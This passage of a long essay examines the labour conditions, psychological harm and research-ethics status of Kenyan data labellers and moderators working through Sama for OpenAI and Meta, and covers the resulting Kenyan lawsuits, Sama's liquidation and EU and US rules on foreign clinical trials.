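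The workers had agreed to a job, but it is doubtful how much they knew about it. Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan told CBS News that she thought Sama had hired her as a translator but ended up reviewing pictures of dismembered bodies. The Next Web reported that workers on the glasses project couldn't refuse footage without risking their jobs. OpenAI, by contrast, told Perrigo it had understood that workers on its own project could opt out of any task without penalty, that Sama would limit their exposure to explicit material, and that one-to-one counselling was available.

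Those are good conditions, and fairly close to what an ethics committee would have asked for, but a committee would also have wanted to know in advance how they would work in practice. The four workers Perrigo interviewed said counselling sessions were rare because of pressure to meet targets. Two said that Sama offered them only group sessions, which Sama denied. If opting out meant losing the $70 bonus, it would also have cost a junior labeller with a basic salary of about $170 a month 29% of the two combined.

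### Are labellers research subjects?

The US Common Rule protects people "about whom" an investigator obtains information, and a label on a passage of hate speech is about the passage rather than the labeller. Academics who hire people online for the same kind of work have argued a good deal about whether this is enough to leave labellers out of research ethics.

*Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* (Kaushik, Lipton and London, 2022) shows how unsettled it is whether crowdworkers count as human research subjects. Crowdworkers are people who do small paid tasks, usually through a website. From 2015 to 2020, the leading conferences on language processing published 703 papers that used crowdworkers, and only 14 mentioned ethics committee approval or an exemption. Universities also differ on what counts as human-subject research. Whittier College in California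 tells its researchers that interviews about things or policies, such as a cafeteria menu, may not count. Loyola University counts any published project whose researchers interact with participants, whatever the questions are about.

Some crowdworkers are clearly research subjects. In one experiment, Kaushik and other colleagues paid people 15 cents for each question they wrote about a text. They paid a second group the same rate plus another 15 cents for each question that fooled an AI model, then compared the two groups' questions. The researchers wanted to know how the incentive changed people's behaviour, so the data were about the workers.

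For ordinary labelling, Kaushik and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. The same task should have the same classification whoever does it.
2. Researchers often label their own data, and nobody thinks they are experimenting on themselves.
3. The labels come from the person who makes them but are about something else.
4. If supplying useful information made someone a subject, every member of every research team would be one.
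5. Labellers are therefore part of the research workforce, and employment rules should protect them.

The argument is convincing as a reading of the regulation. The paper acknowledges grants from Meta and Amazon, which benefit from its conclusion, but that doesn't affect the reasoning. The third step is weaker when labels depend on personal judgment. One Sama worker asked OpenAI whether a story in which a character's consent was ambiguous counted as sexual violence. Two sensible people could answer differently, and a researcher who studied why they disagreed would be studying the labellers.

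A second weakness is that the symmetry between researcher and labeller extends to their task but not to their circumstances. A researcher who finds a passage unbearable can close the file and go for a walk, but a labeller in Nairobi with a quota can't easily do that. A rule designed for researchers' own labelling would therefore protect labellers too little, although this difference doesn't make labellers research subjects.

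Under this definition, the Sama workers would have become human subjects if OpenAI had given half the teams different instructions and published a paper on which half worked more accurately, even though they would have read the same passages for the same pay. Oxford's research ethics committee reviewed Fairwork's plan to interview 32 Sama workers for about an hour each, because Fairwork was collecting information about them, but no such committee had to review the labelling work, in which they might spend months reading about abuse.

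The people the glasses filmed come closer to meeting the definition than the workers do, because it also covers identifiable private information, and a recording of someone's bedroom is clearly private. Meta can still say it was only improving a product, and the rule would not apply to its privately funded work in any case.

### The loophole in the Common Rule

Kaushik and colleagues also found that researchers could study crowdworkers without any review by splitting the work between two teams. The first team pays people to write or label texts, replaces their names with codes and publishes the data. It may not need a committee's approval because it analyses only the texts. The second team downloads the data and analyses the workers. It may not need approval either, because it never deals with the workers and doesn't have their names. A single team that did both parts would need review.

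In 2019, Geva, Goldberg and Berant used published datasets of harmless material to train a model that predicted which crowdworker had written a given text. Another project paid people to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies, and the researchers also sorted the offensive language those people used. Someone could later apply the same method to such a dataset to work out which workers were best at being offensive, which they had not agreed to have measured.

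Kaushik and colleagues propose adding the word "releases" to the regulation, so that a person would count as a subject if researchers obtained information about them through interaction and then used, studied, analysed or released it. The first team would then need approval before publishing the data. This wouldn't stop one team from splitting its own work into two applications and keeping the data private, so Kaushik and colleagues also want committees to judge related studies together. Judging studies together is harder, because AI researchers often decide what to ask only after they have seen the data.

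Closing the loophole is worthwhile but would not have helped the workers in Nairobi, who needed protection from the material they labelled. OpenAI and Meta wanted the workers' labels, and there is no sign that either company planned to publish data that others could use to study them.

### What research ethics would add to labour law

Employment rules already give workers several things that research ethics does not, so simply declaring labellers to be research subjects would be a poor trade:

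| Protection | Research ethics | Labour law |
|---|---|---|
| Information beforehand | Researchers explain the purpose and foreseeable risks in plain language | The employer states the job and the pay, and has a general duty to warn of hazards |
| Leaving | Participants may stop at any time without penalty | Workers may resign, but lose their wages |
| Watching for harm | A committee reviews the plan first and can halt the study later | The employer must keep work safe, and inspectors or courts usually act after something goes wrong |
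| Pay | No minimum | A legal minimum |
| Injury | Researchers must say whether compensation exists, for studies above minimal risk | Workers can claim compensation, though psychological injury is hard to prove |
| Collective bargaining | None | Workers may join a union |

Disclosure would be the easiest research protection to adopt. Sama could have shown applicants a few mild samples and described the rest before they accepted the job. A right to withdraw is harder to provide, since few people can afford to give up their only income. The nearest equivalent would be a right to move to other material at the same total pay. Someone independent of Sama could also have checked workers' mental health regularly and had the power to stop a project. These protections would not be unusual. *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* (2023) notes that psychologists who hire crowdworkers already follow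 common ethical rules.

Kaushik and colleagues leave the protection of ordinary labellers to employment law, which is reasonable only where that law protects them. Kenya's Employment Act of 2007 entitles workers made redundant to severance pay, and to at least a month's notice or a month's pay instead. But Sama could also let fixed-term contracts expire, and Fairwork found that it paid no severance when it did. Nerima Wako-Ojiwa, a Kenyan civil rights activist, told CBS News that the country's labour laws are outdated and don't address digital work. Parliament has also considered a bill that Fairwork says could limit outsourcing firms' liability for labour and human rights violations, and 35 workers went to court to challenge it.

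### A minimum wage, but in which country?

AI researchers have made at least one rule about labellers' pay, though its wording varies. Under the code of ethics of NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, authors must respect the minimum hourly rate "in the region where the work is carried ...". The 2026 handbook repeats this, but the conference's checklist for authors cites the code as requiring "at least the minimum wage in your country". Another version of the checklist refers to the country of the "data collector", which could mean the researcher who wants the data or the worker who gathers it.

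Kenya has no single minimum wage, but Perrigo reports that the minimum for a Nairobi receptionist was $1.52 an hour at the time of the OpenAI contracts. The US federal minimum was $7.25.

| Reading of the rule | Hourly rate | Nine-hour shift |
|---|---|---|
| The worker's country (receptionist's rate) | $1.52 | $13.68 |
| The researcher's country, if that is the US | $7.25 | $65.25 |
| Lowest take-home pay that Perrigo reports | $1.32 | $11.88 |

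The table doesn't prove that Sama paid less than the local legal minimum, because the last row is after tax and legal minimums are normally before tax. OpenAI's $12.50 an hour would have covered the American federal minimum of $7.25 and left Sama $5.25 for everything else. OpenAI said the contracts were worth about $150,000 in the end, which would buy 12,000 hours at that rate. If Sama had needed all its existing margin, raising pay from $1.52 to $7.25 would have cost OpenAI roughly $69,000 more. When Perrigo's article appeared, OpenAI was reportedly discussing a valuation of $29 billion.

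The code's own wording probably takes precedence, since the checklist is presented only as a restatement of it. Using the minimum wage of the researcher's country would also let a Kenyan academic pay Americans hired online $1.52 an hour. Requiring the higher of the two countries' rates would prevent this, but $7.25 an hour comes to about $1,300 a month, more than five times Sama's minimum salary in 2025. A company that had to pay that much might hire in the US instead, and the Kenyan workers would then earn nothing from it.

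A local living wage is a better standard because it is based on what a worker needs to support a household. It would be higher than the legal minimum and much lower than American pay. In 2025 Sama raised its lowest monthly salary in Kenya to 30,805 shillings, about $238. Fairwork found that this was above the legal minimum but below independent estimates of a living wage, partly because Sama's calculation left out food for dependants.

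NeurIPS can enforce its rule only on people who submit papers. A company that buys labels for a product and publishes nothing doesn't have to fill in the checklist. Authors who do fill it in can answer "no" to a question without having their paper automatically rejected.

### Evidence of psychological harm

All four workers in Perrigo's investigation said that the OpenAI project had scarred them mentally. One had recurring visions after reading a description of sexual abuse, and called the work "torture". *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) reports that Michael Geoffrey Asia, who spent eight hours a day labelling pornography for a data company, developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder. These accounts are credible and specific, but they can't show how common such harm is, because people who suffered are more likely to talk to a reporter.

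Content moderators decide which posts Facebook should remove. The Next Web reports that 144 of Sama's moderators had a clinical assessment, and that 81% of those assessed had severe or extremely severe symptoms of PTSD.

This figure has several weaknesses as evidence about labellers. Moderators watched videos of killings and abuse, while OpenAI's labellers mostly read text, and for only a few months. Many former moderators are suing Sama and Meta, and those in the worst condition may have been the most likely to seek an assessment. Without a comparison group or earlier assessments, nobody can say how many would have had symptoms anyway. Still, Sama cut only about 200 jobs when it stopped handling sensitive content in 2023. Even allowing for staff turnover, 117 severe cases is too many for chance or selection alone to explain.

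Labelling street scenes or shop shelves is much less likely to traumatise workers, but it can still exhaust them. Faith, an image labeller whose name Fairwork changed, said that after a shift "you feel like your brain has been locked in a tiny container". The 32 workers in Fairwork's study described strict targets and a fear of dismissal. Fairwork found them through unions, its own contacts and social media, and doesn't present them as a representative sample. Fairwork had asked Sama for access to its offices and permission to survey the whole company, which would have provided better evidence, but Sama agreed to neither.

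A more informative study would test new labellers' mental health before they start and every few months afterwards, and compare those who read violent text with colleagues who draw boxes around cars in images. Sama had both kinds of worker in the same city, on similar contracts, so the study would have been quite cheap. The companies that buy the labels could require such a study in their contracts.

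### Are the jobs better than the alternatives?

Sama has always presented itself as a way out of poverty. In a statement to Quartz, quoted by BigDATAwire, it said it paid between 26,600 and 40,000 shillings a month ($210 to $323), more than double Kenya's minimum wage. The lowest salary in that range is more than double the minimum only if the minimum is below 13,300 shillings. The minimum wage for a receptionist, $1.52 an hour, comes to about 34,000 shillings for 180 hours, so Sama was evidently using the minimum for a different kind of work. Whether the pay looks generous depends on which job a labeller would otherwise have had.

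Workers' choices support Sama to some extent. Many people applied, and the OpenAI labellers protested when the company cancelled a project it considered dangerous. Staff on fixed-term contracts also got paid leave and private health insurance, which many Kenyan jobs don't offer. Sources disagree about how bad the alternatives are. CBS News puts youth unemployment in Kenya at up to 67%, while Fairwork cites a World Bank estimate of 11.9% for people aged 15 to 24. The gap probably comes from different definitions, such as whether to count people who have stopped looking for work or who get by on odd jobs.

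The jobs were also insecure. Sama gave labellers no permanent contracts, even after several years. Between projects it "benched" them, leaving them to wait without pay for a new contract that might not come. Workers told Fairwork that fear of being benched made them work longer hours and keep quiet about problems. Some said they lived hand to mouth or borrowed to get through the month.

Outside pressure has improved some of these conditions. Fairwork first assessed Sama in 2023 and found no evidence that the company met any of Fairwork's ten standards. After Sama promised 24 changes, Fairwork gave it a score of five out of ten. Two years later, Sama had tied contracts to the length of projects and adopted a policy on the right to join a union. But Fairwork could not confirm that it had kept seven of its promises, and the score fell to three. A missing point can mean that Sama failed the standard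 or just that it didn't supply enough evidence.

If the jobs are better than the local alternatives, that is a good reason not to ban them. Companies can also leave when a country demands more. Remotasks, a labelling website run by the US company Scale AI, shut down in Kenya in March 2024 and locked workers out of their accounts, as workers were complaining publicly about unpaid work. Scale AI says it paid for all work that followed its guidelines. But offering better jobs than the local alternatives doesn't excuse a company for hiding what the work involves or making counselling hard to use. Fixing those problems would cost little compared with the $12.50 an hour that OpenAI was already paying.

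### What the labellers are asking for

Asia is now secretary general of the Data Labelers Association, a Kenyan workers' group. According to Koebler, it demands better pay, mental health services and benefits, and an end to harsh non-disclosure agreements. The association also helped to organise WageIndicator's discussion *AI Runs on Human Labour* (2026), about how to set minimum pay for data workers based on the cost of living.

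The demand about non-disclosure agreements may matter most to the public, because most of what it knows about both Sama contracts came from workers who took a risk by talking. Labellers do need to keep some things secret, and the people in the glasses footage would be worse off if workers could describe them to friends. But researchers must give participants a number to call if a study goes wrong, and a labelling contract could similarly tell workers that they may describe their conditions to a doctor, a union, a regulator or a journalist, while still protecting users' identities.

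## The lawsuits against Meta in Kenyan courts

Labellers and moderators in Nairobi can sue the firm that hired them, but the foreign company that ordered the work usually has far more money. Three lawsuits filed in 2022 and 2023 test whether Kenyan courts can hold Meta responsible. Former Facebook moderators who worked for Sama brought two of them, and the third concerns a murder and threats during the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region. By late 2026 none appeared to have gone to trial, and Sama was going out of business.

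### Daniel Motaung's suit

Sama brought Daniel Motaung from South Africa to Nairobi to moderate Facebook posts. In 2019 he led an attempt to form a union, and Sama dismissed him. In the dismissal letter, Sama wrote that Motaung had put its relationship with Facebook at great risk, as Vota (2026) recounts in *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit*. Sama says it fired him for bullying and coercing colleagues.

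Motaung sued Sama and two Meta companies in Kenya's Employment and Labour Relations Court on 10 May 2022. He alleges human trafficking, irregular pay, poor mental health support and union busting. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, he wants compensation for current and former workers and an independent audit of Sama's Nairobi office. He also wants moderators to have the same health care and pay scale as Meta's own employees. The claim to equal health care is stronger than the claim to equal pay, because videos of killings do much the same damage wherever people watch them, while living costs differ a great deal.

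Sama answered that it had dismissed him lawfully, and that a foreigner living outside Kenya could not sue there on behalf of people he did not name. Meta asked the court to remove it from the case, saying that its companies were American and Irish, did no business in Kenya and had never employed him.

In February 2023 Justice Jacob Gakeri refused to remove Meta from Motaung's case. Nothias, in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*, writes that Motaung's lawyers had successfully argued that Meta was a party to his employment contract. But the part of the ruling that the appeal judges later quoted is much narrower. In it, Gakeri thought Motaung needed permission to serve court papers on companies abroad, and that it was fair to let him correct the mistake of not getting it first. He gave that permission in January 2024.

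### The dismissed moderators' suit

In January 2023 Sama stopped moderating content and cut about 200 jobs. Meta's new contractor for the work was Majorel. That March, moderators sued Meta, Sama and Majorel. Going by the case title, there are 183 claimants, though some reports give slightly higher numbers. They allege that the redundancies were a sham, carried out in retaliation for Motaung's suit, and that Meta told Majorel not to hire anyone who had worked for Sama. Many of the moderators had come from other African countries and were left without work permits.

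Each moderator wants a year's gross pay for unfair dismissal and 30 million shillings in damages, according to The Citizen's *Court of Appeal rules Facebook owner can be sued in Kenyan courts*. For 183 people, the damages alone come to about 5.5 billion shillings, or $42 million. An AP report carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre puts their claim at $1.6 billion. This is probably a mix-up with the Ethiopian case, in which the claimants want a fund of 1.6 billion, according to Nothias.

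The moderators won the early rulings. Justice Nduma Nderi temporarily blocked the redundancies and let the workers serve papers on Meta in the US. In June 2023 another judge, Byram Ongaya, ordered Meta to provide medical, psychiatric and psychological care. The labour court also called Meta the moderators' "true employer", partly because they reviewed posts in Facebook's own software.

In August the parties began talks under Willy Mutunga, a former chief justice. The talks were due to last 21 days but collapsed that autumn. Mercy Mutemi, the moderators' lawyer, accused Meta and Sama of "buying time and not being genuine", according to eNCA, a South African broadcaster. In December the court refused to hold Meta in contempt.

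On 20 September 2024, three Court of Appeal judges issued two judgments. One allowed both labour suits against Meta to continue. The other, *Samasource EPZ Limited t/a Sama v Meta Platforms, Incorporated & 186 others* (2024), set aside Ongaya's orders because the judges thought he had "impermissibly and dangerously delved" into disputed matters before a trial. Muthoni (2024), in *Loss and win for Meta and moderators*, reports that this ended the order for care and the orders that had kept the moderators in their jobs. Because of the second judgment, which Nothias doesn't mention, the words "true employer" no longer have any legal effect.

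The judges' concern was reasonable, since Ongaya had written something close to a final verdict. But psychiatric care helps most soon after the harm, and damages paid years later can't replace it. A court could order temporary care without deciding who employed the workers, and require the workers' side or a public fund to repay Meta if Meta won.

Justice Nderi was due to rule in both labour suits on 12 February 2026, but the court postponed the rulings. Meta's appeals had caused much of the earlier delay. The claimants considered asking the chief justice to speed up the cases, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

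Thirty other former moderators have since sued Meta and Sama for 3.6 billion shillings, Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*. That is 120 million shillings (about $930,000) per person, four times the damages that each of the dismissed moderators wants. In November 2026, more than 100 former workers were also demanding accountability for what they called exploitative conditions, according to Nabiswa in *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour*.

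### Facebook and the war in Tigray

On 3 November 2021, a group of men followed Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor, home from his university in Ethiopia and shot him dead. Three weeks earlier, a Facebook post had identified him as Tigrayan and linked him to the Tigray People's Liberation Front, which was at war with the government. Users called him a "snake", and some urged others to act quickly (Gathimba, 2026, *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*).

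His son, Abrham Meareg, sued Meta in Kenya's High Court on 14 December 2022. The other claimants are the Katiba Institute, which also brought the Worldcoin case, and Fisseha Tekle, a legal adviser at Amnesty International. Facebook posts had falsely accused Tekle of being an agent of the Front, and he says he cannot safely return to Ethiopia.

The plaintiffs argue that Facebook's ranking software amplified hateful posts and that Meta removed such posts too slowly or not at all. They want Meta to stop promoting viral hate, hire enough moderators who know the region's languages, and pay into a fund for victims. The case for better moderation may be easier to prove than the claim over the murder, which will probably require showing that the ranking software, and not just the people who wrote the posts, contributed to the killing. Meta would hold any records of how many people the software showed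 the posts to.

In its defence, Meta points out that it is not registered in Kenya. It also argues that this is a contractual dispute, which Facebook's terms of service require to be heard in US courts. The contract argument fits the case badly, because someone killed by a mob over a Facebook post may never have accepted those terms. US courts would also be a poor alternative now that the US Supreme Court has closed the Alien Tort Statute to claims like these.

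In April 2025 the High Court let the case continue, reasoning that Facebook had been operating a content review centre in Nairobi when the claimants filed their petition. Meta told the court that Sama had stopped this work three months after the filing. The court also thought the questions about rights online were important enough for a bench of several judges. It was due to hear Meta's objections to new evidence on 12 November 2026, almost four years after the filing. By then the parties were still arguing about what the case should include, and the truce that ended the Tigray war had collapsed.

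### Can a foreign company be sued where its contractor works?

A court needs power over both the type of dispute and the particular defendant. Kenya's labour court can clearly hear disputes about dismissals in Nairobi. Meta denied that the court had power over Meta itself. Its argument, as the Court of Appeal recorded it in *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (2024), was roughly this:

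1. Meta's two companies are registered in the US and Ireland, and have no physical or virtual presence in Kenya.
2. Kenya's constitution and laws do not apply outside its borders.
3. Sama, a Kenyan company, signed the workers' contracts and accepts that it was their employer.
4. A Kenyan court has no power over a foreign company until it has allowed the claimant to serve papers abroad, and Motaung sued without this permission.
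5. The court should therefore remove Meta from the cases.

Mutemi replied that Facebook has millions of users in Kenya, and that Meta earns money from them and pays the country's digital service tax. She cited an Australian ruling that an American company did business in Australia because it had many online customers there. She also pointed out that the alleged violations took place in Nairobi, so the case didn't involve applying Kenyan law abroad. On the contracts, she relied on a 2005 Kenyan judgment which, by her account, held that a company that assigns and supervises outsourced work remains liable if the work harms someone.

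Meta's lawyer answered that a foreign company can trade in Kenya only after complying with the country's company law. But a company that hasn't registered as the law requires may still trade there. If being unregistered were proof that a company didn't trade in Kenya, any foreign company could avoid Kenyan courts by not registering.

The appeal judges rejected Meta's appeals without deciding which side was right. They thought that several points were disputed questions of fact:

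- whether Meta does business in Kenya through its online services
- whether it employed the moderators
- whether the alleged violations happened there

A judge can settle such questions only after hearing evidence at a full trial, and Meta had not even filed a sworn statement. A defendant can end a case early on a pure point of law, but only by assuming that the other side's facts are correct. Courts can also strike out a hopeless case, but the judges did not think these cases were hopeless.

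Reports that Meta "can be sued in Kenya" are correct in that the suits can continue, but Meta may still persuade the trial judge that it does no business in Kenya or was never the employer. The Court of Appeal also did not decide whether Kenya's bill of rights binds a company like Meta. In the Worldcoin case, the High Court held that the bill of rights binds private companies, but those defendants had a Kenyan agent and had objected late.

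This approach has a drawback for foreign companies with much weaker links to Kenya than Meta. Suppose a French supermarket buys beans from a Kenyan farm, and an injured farmhand sues both in Nairobi. The supermarket might have to go through a whole trial before it could show that it should not have been sued there. A short early hearing on that question alone, with witnesses, would be fairer to both sides. It would also have spared the moderators years of argument about whether the court could consider the question.

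The High Court's ruling in the Ethiopian case bases jurisdiction on a more definite but narrower ground, a review centre that was open in December 2022. Someone endangered by a Facebook post today would need a different link to Kenya, such as Meta's income from Kenyan users.

If the workers win and Meta refuses to pay, they might have to ask an American or Irish court to enforce the judgment. Meta could raise its objections to jurisdiction again there.

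### Protecting workers while competing for contracts

Soon after Meta lost its appeal, Kenya's government moved to change the law through the Business Laws (Amendment) Bill 2024. Thirty-five workers, including moderators and drivers for ride-hailing apps, went to the High Court to stop it. In *Kenya*, a report for the news site Hapa Kenya, Samson Nderi (2025) writes that the workers accuse Meta and Sama of lobbying for the bill to protect themselves from future lawsuits, and the Senate of passing it without properly consulting the public.

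The workers also say that the president announced on 9 December 2024 that he would change the law to protect Sama from lawsuits. They add that the majority leader confirmed that technology companies had threatened to withdraw their investments unless the bill passed. In September 2025, the National Assembly still had to consider the bill, and the court had set a hearing for 14 October. It is unclear what has happened to the bill since.

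If the workers reported these statements accurately, Kenya is close to a clear case of a state deliberately weakening protection. Gathimba goes further and argues that a government eager for outsourcing jobs has effectively sided with Meta in the courts too.

But there is evidence to support the government's case for the jobs. Vota describes a study of 1,115 young people in Nairobi who applied for training at Sama. The economists David Atkin and Antoinette Schoar randomly assigned some to training and others to training plus a referral for a job at Sama. Those who got a referral earned 37% more per month than the comparison group (60% more for women), and their unemployment rate was 10 percentage points lower. Training without a referral made no difference after two and a half years, so the benefit seems to have come from the job itself.

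This is much better evidence than Sama's own claims about its former workers. It shows that the jobs raised incomes at a time when Sama was hiring for a large client. It doesn't measure psychological harm, or what happens when more than a thousand people with the same skills lose their jobs in one month, as they did in April 2026.

The study also supports attracting the jobs more than it supports the bill. The workers earned more because they had the jobs, and a right to sue Meta would have reduced their earnings only if it drove the work away. Whether it would depends on the cost. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for labelling. If insurance against injury claims added 50 cents, the price would rise by 4%. Some clients might leave over that, but a company has good reason to threaten to leave even if it intends to stay.

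Competition between countries makes such threats more effective. If Kenya protects clients from lawsuits, Uganda or Ghana can do the same. Each country may then have about as many contracts as before, but workers with fewer rights. London and Zollman feared the same kind of auction when poor communities compete to host medical research. A minimum standard adopted jointly by several African governments would help, although each would be tempted to undercut it.

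A legislature may reasonably decide that clients should not be liable for everything their contractors do. A law that also blocks existing claims is much harder to justify, because the moderators did their work under the old rules. The conflict of interest also affects enforcement, since a ministry that is trying to win a contract from Meta is poorly placed to inspect the contractor's counselling rooms. An inspectorate that doesn't report to the officials promoting outsourcing would do this better.

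The Oversight Lab, the group supporting the 35 workers, wants investigations, compensation and tighter regulation of the industry, according to *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026). After the April redundancies, the group said that Kenya's current strategies "are harming our youth", in a statement quoted in WeeTracker's *Kenyan Data Workers Who Flagged Meta Smart Glasses Sex Videos Fired*.

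### Sama's liquidation

On 9 November 2026, Perrigo (2026) reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* that Sama was winding down and liquidating its assets. He had seen a letter to Sama's creditors that blamed lawsuits.

Losing Meta, its largest known client, probably contributed at least as much to Sama's failure as the lawsuits did, though supporters of the bill could present the failure as proof that lawsuits destroy jobs. Sama lost most of its work for Meta that spring, when Meta ended what Sama called a "major engagement", according to AP's *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026). Legal bills and the risk of a large award may well have scared off lenders and new clients. But the moderators' suits had been running for more than three years without an award of damages, and Sama survived until a few months after it lost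 the contract.

The effect on the claimants depends partly on which company is closing. The labour suits name Sama's Kenyan company, Samasource Kenya EPZ, which is legally separate from its parent in San Francisco. If the liquidation covers the Kenyan company, the moderators will have to compete with its other creditors. Lenders with a claim on particular assets are usually paid first, and damages for injury tend to rank low.

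Suppose a court awards one moderator 30 million shillings, and Sama has enough left to pay 5% of such debts. The sum that reaches the moderator depends on how the court divides responsibility:

| Who must pay | From Sama | From Meta | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sama alone | 1.5m | 0 | 1.5m |
| Each company owes half | 0.75m | 15m | 15.75m |
| Each company is liable for the whole sum | 1.5m | 28.5m | 30m |

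The argument about Meta's role was partly about principle before the liquidation, but it may now decide whether the moderators receive anything substantial. They also need Sama's records, such as emails and instructions from Meta, to prove who controlled the work. Their lawyers would be wise to ask the court to have these preserved before a liquidator closes the offices and the managers leave.

### Who should answer for harm along the chain

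The case for holding only the direct employer responsible is that it hires the workers, pays them and sees them every day. A client with hundreds of suppliers can't watch all of them, and workers know whom to sue. This reasoning makes sense for Motaung's dismissal. Sama decided to fire him, and its fear of losing Facebook's business doesn't show that anyone at Facebook asked it to fire him.

The rule works less well for decisions that the client made. The moderators reviewed Facebook posts all day in Facebook's software, which also measured their screen time and movement, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Sama could have provided better counselling, but Meta was better placed to reduce how much violent material each person saw, and the fee it paid limited what Sama could spend on care. The rule does not help Meareg's family, who never worked for any company in the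 chain.

It also lets a client leave when the contractor gets into trouble. *Mass layoffs in Kenya raise serious concerns*, by the labour rights group Equidem, accuses Meta of cutting its ties and walking away from documented harm. If the courts accept that Sama alone was responsible, the workers' only defendant will be a company that is closing, whatever Meta's reason for ending the contract.

The alternative is to hold the company that controls the work responsible, but control comes in degrees. Meta had used Sama since 2017, and at first about 1,500 Sama staff did its work, whereas OpenAI's contracts with Sama were much smaller and shorter. Both companies gave Sama instructions, as any customer does. If giving instructions were enough to make a customer responsible, the French supermarket would be responsible for every accident on the bean farm.

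Under a narrower rule, the company whose decision caused a harm would be responsible for it. Meta would answer for the amount of violent material, and Sama for counselling sessions that workers could not use. If Meta told Majorel not to hire former Sama workers, both would be responsible. Meta alone would answer for how Facebook ranked posts in Ethiopia. A court would have to do more than read the employment contract, but each company would have a reason to prevent the harm it can control.

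If the contractor is at fault and has no money, injured workers still go uncompensated. The client should therefore guarantee compensation for injuries caused by the work it ordered, though not for unrelated wrongs such as a supervisor's theft. Meta could object that this would attract lawsuits because claimants prefer a rich defendant, but they would still have to prove their injuries, and a client can reduce its risk by requiring contractors to carry insurance. Setting aside 50 cents an hour for each of the 1,108 people Sama made redundant would have cost about $1.1 million a year.

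## What European and US law requires of trials and data from abroad

The moderators suing Meta must first persuade Kenyan courts to accept jurisdiction over a foreign company. The EU and the US can also influence what companies do abroad by deciding which products may enter their markets. Both make the approval of a new drug depend partly on how researchers treated people in foreign trials. For AI systems, European law mainly requires that the product be safe for people in Europe, and does much less to protect patients elsewhere whose records helped train it.

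### Drugs tested outside Europe

A company that wants a single approval of a medicine for the whole EU applies to the European Medicines Agency (EMA). Under Regulation 726/2004, the application must include a statement that any trials outside the EU met the ethical requirements of the EU's law on clinical trials. The preamble adds that officials should verify this and check that the trials followed good clinical practice, an international standard that includes ethics committee review and informed consent.

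The legal scholar Joanne Scott calls this kind of rule territorial extension. In her account, as explained in *Accounting for EU external effects* (Van Kolfschooten, Parwani and Perehudoff, 2026), something inside the EU must trigger the rule, such as an application to sell a drug there, and officials must look at conduct abroad to decide whether the company has complied. The EU can refuse to approve a drug because of what researchers did at a hospital in Zambia, without claiming authority over the hospital.

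EMA's *Clinical trials submitted in marketing-authorisation applications to the European Medicines Agency* (2013) covers the main trials behind 677 applications from 2005 to 2011:

| Region | Patients | Share of patients | Trial sites | Inspections requested, 1997–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU and its close partners | 342,179 | 38.1% | 25,420 | 166 |
| North America | 305,762 | 34.1% | 29,807 | 93 |
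| Rest of the world | 249,950 | 27.8% | 15,064 | 98 |
| Africa (part of the rest of the world) | 23,165 | 2.6% | 1,024 | 12 |

About four in five of the African patients were in South Africa. The "rest of the world" also includes Australia, Israel and Japan, so 27.8% is not the share from poor countries. It is a share of patients, although Van Kolfschooten and colleagues describe it as a share of trials. The figures leave out most early trials and all drugs that never reached an application, so they understate how much testing took place abroad.

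### Did the European rule protect anyone?

Nobody has measured whether the rule gave these patients extra protection. Van Kolfschooten and colleagues acknowledge the lack of data but think it reasonable to assume that it gave them some. That is plausible, because a company whose trial fails an ethical check may lose its European sales.

The checks are mostly on paper, however. EMA staff confirm that the application contains the ethics statement and a list of the foreign trials, and that the study reports describe ethics committee review and how researchers obtained consent. Pfizer's trial in Kano would probably have passed these checks, because only a visit to the hospital would have shown that its letter of ethical approval was doubtful.

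EMA's scientific committee requested 357 inspections between 1997 and 2011, or about one for every 200 sites in the table. The rate was higher for African sites, at about one for every 85. A sponsor could expect most of its hospitals to receive no visit, but its chance of an inspection somewhere was higher than any single site's because one application can rely on hundreds of sites. Inspectors examined at least part of 21 of the 117 applications from 2010 and 24 of the 108 from 2011, or about one in five.

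AstraZeneca's antipsychotic drug Seroquel received an approval in 2007. Van Kolfschooten and colleagues report that its placebo trials took place almost entirely in poorer countries, including India and the Philippines. If those trials supported a European application, the ethics statement did not stop the kind of study that critics most wanted to prevent.

EMA's *Reflection paper on ethical and GCP aspects of clinical trials* (2012) gave the agency's assessors more detailed guidance on placebos, comparison drugs and consent in foreign trials, but it came too late to affect the figures above. A useful test of the rule would compare trials meant for European approval with similar trials not meant for it in the same hospitals, and ask patients in both what researchers had told them.

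### Foreign trials and the US regulator

A sponsor can get FDA permission for an investigational drug or device before a foreign study starts. The agency's requirements for consent and ethics committees then apply, according to FDA's *Acceptance of Foreign Clinical Studies*. A sponsor can also run a foreign study without that permission and submit the results later. For drugs, FDA guidance states that such a study must have followed good clinical practice.

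Until 2008, the FDA required these foreign drug studies to follow the 1989 version of the Declaration of Helsinki. FDA (2008) replaced that requirement with one to follow good clinical practice. Health advocates objected that the change weakened ethical protection, as Relias Media's *FDA amended rule on non-IND foreign trials criticized* reports.

The FDA had a reasonable case for the change, because good clinical practice covers the reliability of the data as well as ethics and gives inspectors more definite things to check. But the critics were right that the change dropped an important rule, the Declaration's requirement that comparison groups get the best proven treatment, which was at issue in the zidovudine dispute. Good clinical practice leaves the choice of comparison treatment largely to the ethics committee. A placebo trial like the one Discovery Laboratories planned for Surfaxin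 could meet the current American standard if a local committee approved it and the parents agreed.

Since February 2019, a similar US rule has covered foreign studies of medical devices, which include many AI diagnostic tools. The rule applies to studies that test a device on people, but it sets no conditions on how a company obtained the old medical records it used to train the software.

### An AI model trained on African patients' records

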